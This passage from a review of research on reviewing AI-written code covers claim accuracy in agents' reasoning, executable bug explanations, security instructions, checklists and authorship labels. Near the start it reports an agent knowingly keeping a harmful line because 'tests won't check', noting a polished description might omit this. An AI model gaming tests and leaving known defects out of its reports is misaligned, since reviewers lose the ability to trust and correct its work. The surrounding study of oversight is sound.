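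The type of claim gives some guidance on which claims to check. By the checker's count, 5.5% of claims about the task's requirements were false, compared with 13.5% of claims about the existing code and 14.7% of claims that a particular fix would work. A rationale could therefore focus on the few facts about existing code that the change relies on and link to where reviewers can check each one. The study did not test whether reviewers would catch more errors with such a rationale.

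The study used the models' raw reasoning, which differs from a description written for a reviewer. Wang and colleagues chose models with publicly available reasoning because commercial models typically hide it. They also excluded claims about the agent's own edits, which a pull request description would normally contain. In one attempt that passed the tests, the agent knowingly kept a line that could disrupt loops over lists because, it reasoned, "tests won't check". A reviewer would probably want to know this, but a polished description may omit it because the agent has little reason to include it.

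### Turning an explanation into a test

A claim is easier to check when a computer can test it. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) describes a tool that reads a bug report and the faulty program, then produces an explanation that can run as a test. The explanation has three parts: the inputs that trigger the bug, the faulty values inside the program, and the wrong result a user would see. The first and last parts form a property-based test, which tries many inputs automatically and checks that a stated rule holds for all of them.

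For the discount example, an invented test of this kind in Python could be:

```python
@given(level=integers(2, 4), price=integers(1, 1000))
def test_discount(level, price):
    assert isclose(final_price(level, price), 0.9 * price)
```

The first line generates membership levels from 2 to 4 and various prices. The last line requires the final price to be 90% of the original. The test fails on the faulty code as soon as it tries level 2, and a correct patch would make it pass. A reviewer still has to decide whether the rule is right, but the test checks whether the code follows it.

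Kang and colleagues ran such tests on 396 patches that the coding agent SpecRover had written for real issues in Python projects. They counted a patch as correct only if it passed the benchmark's tests and, on manual inspection, behaved the same as the developers' fix. The comparison included tests written by another agent, OpenHands, and SpecRover's own check of its patches. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

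| Source of the check | Wrong patches rejected, of 245 | Correct patches rejected, of 151 | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeSherpa | 105 (43%) | 19 (13%) | 0.97 |
| SpecRover | 29 (12%) | 4 (3%) | 0.75 |
| OpenHands | 47 (19%) | 15 (10%) | 0.41 |

AutoCodeSherpa rejected more than twice as many wrong patches as either alternative. Part of its advantage over SpecRover came from being stricter, since it also rejected more correct patches, but it was somewhat better at telling correct patches from wrong ones. Its rejections were fairly informative, and its passes much less so. Of the 124 patches it rejected, 105 (85%) were wrong. Of the 272 it passed, 132 (49%) were correct, compared with 38% of all the patches.

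AutoCodeSherpa's executable explanations missed 140 wrong patches for three reasons. In 53 cases, the test checked only that an error message had disappeared, so any patch that suppressed the error could pass. In 51, the bug report did not fully describe the correct behaviour. In the other 36, the patch fixed the reported problem but lacked further changes that the developers had made and the report did not mention. A reviewer might reasonably accept such a patch. Excluding those 36, AutoCodeSherpa rejected about half of the wrong patches.

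AutoCodeSherpa derives its explanation from the bug report and the old code, without using the patch. The explanation can therefore contradict the patch, whereas an agent that explains its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. But the explanation can also be wrong. Both the triggering inputs and the expected result were right for only 73% of the 433 issues for which the tool produced a test. The tool rejected 19 correct patches, 15 of them because the generated test was wrong.

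No human reviewers took part, so the experiment does not show whether people would recognise a wrong test. Kang and colleagues argue that developers would probably trust explanations of this accuracy, citing earlier research in which about three quarters of developers considered 75% accuracy trustworthy. That would be a problem if developers also trusted the incorrect explanations, and programmers in the experiment on assertions missed about half of the incorrect assertions.

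## Instructions, checklists and authorship labels

Rationales, runtime values and comments from a second model give reviewers more to examine. A team can also leave the change as it is and alter what reviewers know or intend when they open it. An instruction can name a kind of problem to look for, a checklist can break that goal into separate items, and an authorship label can state that an AI wrote the code. All three take little effort to add, and experiments have compared reviews of the same code with and without each one.

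### An instruction to look for security problems

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested an instruction and two checklists on a Java change that let people register for a web service. The researchers wrote the 160-line change themselves and put two security flaws in it. The first was that when a database query failed, the program wrote the query to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The second was that the program protected passwords with MD5, an old hashing algorithm that attackers can now break quickly. Hashing turns a password into a scrambled code. Two security engineers who tried the review beforehand found both flaws.

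The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to four groups. Of these participants, 71% reported at least three years of professional software development. The researchers asked everyone to take the review seriously and to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. One group received no further instruction. The researchers also told a second group that they were interested in security problems and gave it a definition of a vulnerability, but did not say whether the code contained any.

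The other two groups received the same instruction and a checklist. For the first checklist, the researchers cut a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that promotes web security, to 22 questions. It included one question about each flaw and several that did not apply to the change. The second had seven questions, all relevant to the change. Participants could answer each question with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", and saw a warning if they tried to finish with questions unanswered.

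| Group | People | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

The instruction made a large difference. Across both flaws, people without it made 12% of the possible detections, and people in the other three groups made 54%. That is about 4.5 times the detection rate and 8.6 times the odds. The paper's abstract gives the effect as eight times the probability of detection, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

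Participants' explanations suggest that many could have recognised the flaws but were not looking for them. Among people without the instruction, the most common reason for missing the logged password was that they had concentrated on something other than security. Three people said finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. The only person without the instruction who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

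Other studies that Braz and colleagues cite support this interpretation. In an earlier experiment by the same team, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it after learning that the code contained one. A different team gave 40 computer science students a programming task that involved storing passwords. None of the students given the ordinary task description stored them securely, while 12 of those explicitly asked for a secure solution implemented at least some protection.

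However, the instruction may have changed what people reported as well as what they noticed. A reviewer who sees MD5 in an ordinary review might consider it too minor to mention, or somebody else's concern, but would report it after reading that the researchers cared about security. Braz and colleagues did not report how often people wrongly called safe code insecure, so sensitivity (d′) cannot be calculated. A general increase in suspicion may explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because people had to identify the particular flaw.

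The effect could also be smaller in daily work. A participant in an experiment who reads a special request about security may guess there is something to find. If the same sentence appeared above every pull request, and most of the changes were safe, reviewers could start to ignore it. The experiment involved a single review, so it did not test this.

### What the checklists added

Neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction alone. The scoring may even have favoured the checklists slightly, because the researchers used people's answers to the questions as well as their written remarks to decide whether they had found a flaw.

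The checklists could still have a modest benefit or harm. The 95% intervals for the two checklists and two flaws, calculated from the paper's standard errors, range from about a third to about four times the odds with the instruction alone. The researchers had calculated that they needed 143 people for their main comparison, but they had only 117 without the group that received no instruction.

Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it had helped. Some had overlooked the password in the log until they read a question on the list and went back to the code. Others had found the flaws before they looked at the list, and a few had read it only after finishing the review or had ignored it. The groups detected the logged password at equal rates, so the people who credited the checklist might have found the flaw anyway, or the checklist might have distracted about as many people as it helped.

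A checklist also cannot replace knowledge. Most people who missed the MD5 flaw despite having a checklist said they did not know enough. One had considered MD5 during the review and decided it was a good choice. Such a person would confidently answer yes to a checklist question about whether the program uses a strong algorithm.

Earlier experiments on checklists had mixed results. Many of them concerned formal inspections, an older and more structured kind of review. According to Braz and colleagues, one experiment with students found that a checklist helped them find more problems and halved their false alarms. Three others found no significant difference, including two on inspecting software requirements.

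### Whether looking for security problems costs other defects

A reviewer who concentrates on passwords and logs may overlook an incorrect discount. The experiment could not detect whether this happened, because Braz and colleagues had removed every problem they knew of except the security defects. This made the comparison between groups cleaner, but the large gain in the table applies only to finding security defects.

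According to the published counts, finding one security flaw did not keep people from finding the other. Of the 117 people given an instruction, 54 found the logged password, and 43 of those (80%) also found the use of MD5. Among the 63 who missed the password, 48% found the use of MD5. Skill probably explains much of this difference, since a person who knows about one flaw is likely to know about the other. The same instruction covered both flaws, so the result is weak evidence about defects outside it.

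In experiments by Spadini's team, a comment about one type of bug did not make reviewers overlook others, but reading the tests first seems to have made them pay less attention to the maintainability of the production code. An instruction that defines the purpose of the whole review could have a stronger effect than either of these.

A suitable experiment would plant security flaws and ordinary bugs in the same change, along with safe code that looks suspicious, and randomly give half the reviewers the security instruction. If the instruction did make reviewers miss more of the other defects, a team could still use it by giving two reviewers different goals, or by using it only for code that handles passwords, payments or similar data.

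### A checklist that controls the order of the review

Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested whether a checklist would work better if the software led reviewers through it. They hired 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed the results of 67. Most did not regularly review code, and many were tired, since 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day.

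Each developer reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. The first had 31 lines on display and three defects. The other two each covered seven files. Change A had 490 lines and nine defects. Change B had 233 lines and ten defects, but it had more branches and loops, and the researchers regarded it as the most complex. Some defects were original and others were planted. The researchers told all participants to look only for functional defects, meaning errors in what the program does.

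One group reviewed the code without guidance. Another had a checklist of 18 items beside the code, grouped by whether they applied to the whole change, to a class (a unit of Java code that contains methods) or to a single method. Each defect had at least one relevant item, but no item pointed directly to a defect. Reviewers could use the items in any order, and they could finish without ticking them all, but they saw a warning if they left any unticked.

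The third group had a guided checklist with the same items. The software first showed the general items, then went through the classes and methods one by one. For each, it highlighted the relevant code and showed only the items that applied there. Reviewers had to mark an item as checked before they could continue. Unlike the explanation gate for students, the checklist did not require evidence that reviewers had done the check.

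| Mean result | Unguided | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Short change* | | | |
| Defects found | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Minutes | 13.8 | 13.3 | 24.8 |
| Cognitive load, from 1 to 7 | 4.71 | 4.60 | 4.51 |
| *Change A* | | | |
| Defects found | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Minutes | 15.0 | 18.7 | 28.4 |
| Cognitive load, from 1 to 7 | 5.14 | 4.86 | 5.16 |
| *Change B* | | | |
| Defects found | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
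| Minutes | 17.0 | 16.8 | 29.4 |
| Cognitive load, from 1 to 7 | 5.31 | 4.68 | 5.04 |

Reviewers with the guided checklist did best on the short change, and those with the ordinary checklist did best on change B. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues take this as a sign that close guidance suits simple reviews and that complex ones call for more freedom. But reviewers found few defects in either change. The percentages for change B imply that 25 people without guidance found three defects in total, 20 people with the checklist found eight, and 13 people with the guided version found three. On the short change, the three groups found six, nine and nine defects in total. One or two unusually good reviewers in a group could account for these differences.

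The statistical evidence is correspondingly weak. The three groups did not differ significantly in the share of defects they found on any of the changes. In a separate regression, the guided checklist's advantage on the short change was significant (p < 0.05), but it disappeared when the researchers controlled for stress, hours worked, review time and cognitive load. This adjustment may be too strict, because the guidance could have helped by making reviewers spend more time. The ordinary checklist's advantage on change B reached only p < 0.1. With two kinds of guidance tested on three changes, one or two results at that level could easily be due to chance.

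The ordinary checklist had a clearer advantage on change B in efficiency, the number of defects found per unit of time (p < 0.05). The paper labels the unit as minutes in one place and hours in another, so only the ratios between groups are informative. Over the whole experiment, average efficiency with the ordinary checklist was about 1.7 times that of unguided review, though the difference was not significant. With the guided version it was about half.

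The guided reviews took 82 minutes in total on average, compared with 51 for unguided reviews and 52 with the ordinary checklist. The medians were closer, at 53, 42 and 46 minutes, so a few very slow participants seem to have raised the guided average. On the two larger changes, the guided group still spent much more time than the others but did not find clearly more defects.

The researchers had expected guidance to help by reducing cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory. They measured it with a questionnaire about difficulty and effort. The ordinary checklist reduced the reported load on change B (p < 0.01). On the short change, however, people who reported a higher load found more defects (p < 0.05). The researchers suggest that these inexperienced reviewers had to make an effort to find anything. A low rating, like a short review time, may therefore reflect either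 an easier task or less effort.

Another explanation for the poor results is that many participants did not understand the code. On average, they correctly answered 1.45 of four multiple-choice questions about change A and 1.37 of three about change B. A checklist is little help to someone who cannot follow the method being checked, whatever order the items appear in. More experienced reviewers might benefit more from either version of the checklist, or they might find the guided version even more annoying.

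Both checklist experiments used human-written code, so they do not show whether a checklist based on coding agents' typical mistakes would help. It is unclear whether anyone has run a similar trial on changes written by agents.

### Telling developers that an AI wrote the code

An authorship label could make people more careful or remind them of mistakes that AI systems often make, even though it does not identify a problem in the code. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 28 people, mostly students. They had an average of 5.5 years of programming experience, but 12 had only just finished an introductory Java course.

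The participants worked on a path-finding algorithm, a calculator and a program for managing a zoo. GitHub Copilot had written the code, and the researchers had chosen prompts that led it to make representative errors, such as giving lions feathers in the zoo program. The three projects contained 12 bugs in all. Participants had 20 minutes per project to check the code, fix it and make it work with the rest of the program. They could run the code and use Copilot, but not search the internet.

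The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the others nothing about its origin. Afterwards, 11 of the 14 people in the uninformed group said they had not realised the code came from an AI, so the two groups did differ in what they believed.

| Mean result | Not informed | Informed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs repaired | 44.6% | 57.7% | 0.042 |
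| Searches and jumps through the code, per task | 2.8 | 4.6 | 0.078 |
| Seconds with eyes fixed on a word or symbol | 207 | 254 | 0.050 |
| Seconds reading the task description | 67 | 49 | 0.029 |
| Uses of Copilot, per task | 6.1 | 11.2 | 0.093 |
| Self-reported effort | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.042 |

If every participant is counted for all 12 bugs, the informed group repaired 97 of a possible 168, compared with 75 for the other group. The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also reported more effort and seem to have searched more, using commands that find where the program defines or uses a piece of code. Tang and colleagues conclude that labelling AI-generated code could help developers handle it.

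The evidence for the change in search behaviour is weaker than for the repairs. The researchers compared more than a dozen measures of behaviour and workload and treated p-values below 0.10 as partially significant, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the code comments that had served as Copilot's prompts, which would be a sensible way to check whether the code did what was asked. But the paper defines its measure as time on code divided by time on comments, so the informed group's higher value, as printed, would mean that they spent relatively less time on comments.

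Increased use of Copilot could also explain the better repairs. People who knew that Copilot had written the code may have been more inclined to ask it for corrections, which would have helped them fix bugs but not find them. A reviewer who only approves or rejects a change would not get this benefit.

Every piece of AI-generated code in the experiment contained a bug, so a participant who distrusted all code labeled as AI-generated would have done well. The result therefore does not show that participants became better at telling good code from bad.

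Other experiments suggest that authorship labels can affect whether people accept code, regardless of its quality. Tang and colleagues describe one in which participants were less likely to accept pull requests that appeared to come from a machine. In another, automatic repair tools had produced all the patches, but the researchers labelled some as human-written. Participants' eyes moved over the patches differently depending on the label.

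### Labels on suggested revisions

A larger experiment found no clear effect of labels. *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) studied suggested revisions, small edits that someone proposes in response to a review comment and that a developer can accept on GitHub with one click. The 385 participants reviewed a change that included a revision and decided whether to accept it. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether the label attributed the revision to a human or an AI, and they controlled for whether the revision was correct.

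Singh and colleagues distinguished over-compliance, which means accepting an incorrect revision, from under-compliance, which means rejecting a correct one. More suspicion of AI would reduce over-compliance but increase under-compliance, whereas better judgement would reduce over-compliance without that increase. They found no statistically supported effect of the label on either outcome, so the experiment doesn't support the view that the label improved reviewers' judgement or that it simply made them more or less willing to accept revisions.

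The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect. If the researchers divided participants evenly between labels and between correct and incorrect revisions, about 96 people judged an incorrect revision under each label. With groups that size, a 10-percentage-point difference in how many accepted it could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was more complex (p < 0.05), and there was no statistically supported sign that this effect depended on the label. The result fits the view that people check less when checking takes more effort. It also fits the other account of shallow checking, since Singh and colleagues expected complexity to push people towards quick, heuristic judgements. Either way, reviewers were most likely to accept an incorrect revision in the code they most needed to check, and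 knowing that it came from an AI did not measurably reduce that risk.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* describes the evidence on labels as mixed and dependent on the task and the outcome. The tasks in the two experiments did differ. Tang's participants spent up to 20 minutes repairing a program that was certain to be faulty, while Singh's made a decision about one small edit that might have been correct. The meaning of a label may also have changed between the studies. Few of Tang's uninformed participants suspected AI involvement, but a developer in 2026 may assume that AI helped write almost any change, regardless of its label.

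Jarmak warns that reviewers may notice a label less in a codebase where nearly every change carries it. A single label on a pull request is also crude, because the request may combine human-written code, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs. Jarmak recommends that teams decide which review decision a label should influence, then measure whether reviewers behave differently, instead of counting labeled changes.

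More detailed records may be useful for other reasons, such as helping someone investigating a failure work out whether it came from the original generation, a human edit or a combination of the two. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* includes authorship records among the kinds of evidence that researchers still need to test for an effect on review quality.

### Why the instruction helped more than the checklists

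One explanation is that a specific goal helps reviewers know what to look for. A reviewer looking for security problems has a reason to check what the error-handling code writes to the log and who can read it, but would otherwise see the same lines as routine. This would also explain why checklists added so little in both experiments. Each checklist group had the same goal as its comparison group, either finding security problems or finding functional defects, so the checklist only broke that goal into smaller parts.

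It is also a plausible reason for the weak effect of labels. A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote the code still does not know what to look for, unless they already have a good idea of what AI systems get wrong. Some of Tang's participants did, and said they would concentrate on the logic because they trusted Copilot's syntax. This may have helped with errors as characteristic as a lion with feathers, but it would be less useful for a small revision that looks reasonable.

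Irrelevant checklist items do not explain these disappointing results, although they are commonly blamed for wasting reviewers' attention. Braz and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting their list from 22 items to seven. With either list, 46% of people found the logged password. For MD5, the figures were 57% with the long list and 68% with the short one, a difference well within chance. The guided checklist also hid items that did not apply to the highlighted code, but its users did not find clearly more defects in the larger changes. Irrelevant items may still be a serious problem in much longer lists, such as the original 78 items.

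The effort of working through items, even relevant ones, better explains the guided checklist's results. Five questions about each of 20 methods would amount to 100 checks, most of them on code with nothing wrong. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues found that people who took longer with the guided version also rated it as less usable. By the end, they may have been ticking items just to finish. An instruction lets reviewers spend most of their time on the few places where the kind of problem it describes could occur.

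An instruction can only help with problems that someone thought to name and that the reviewer can recognise. For changes by coding agents, an instruction could ask reviewers to look for cases that the code fails to handle, since many faulty patches leave something out. This would add only one sentence, but it would do little for a reviewer who does not know what the software is supposed to do, just as an instruction to check security would do little for one who believes that MD5 is secure.
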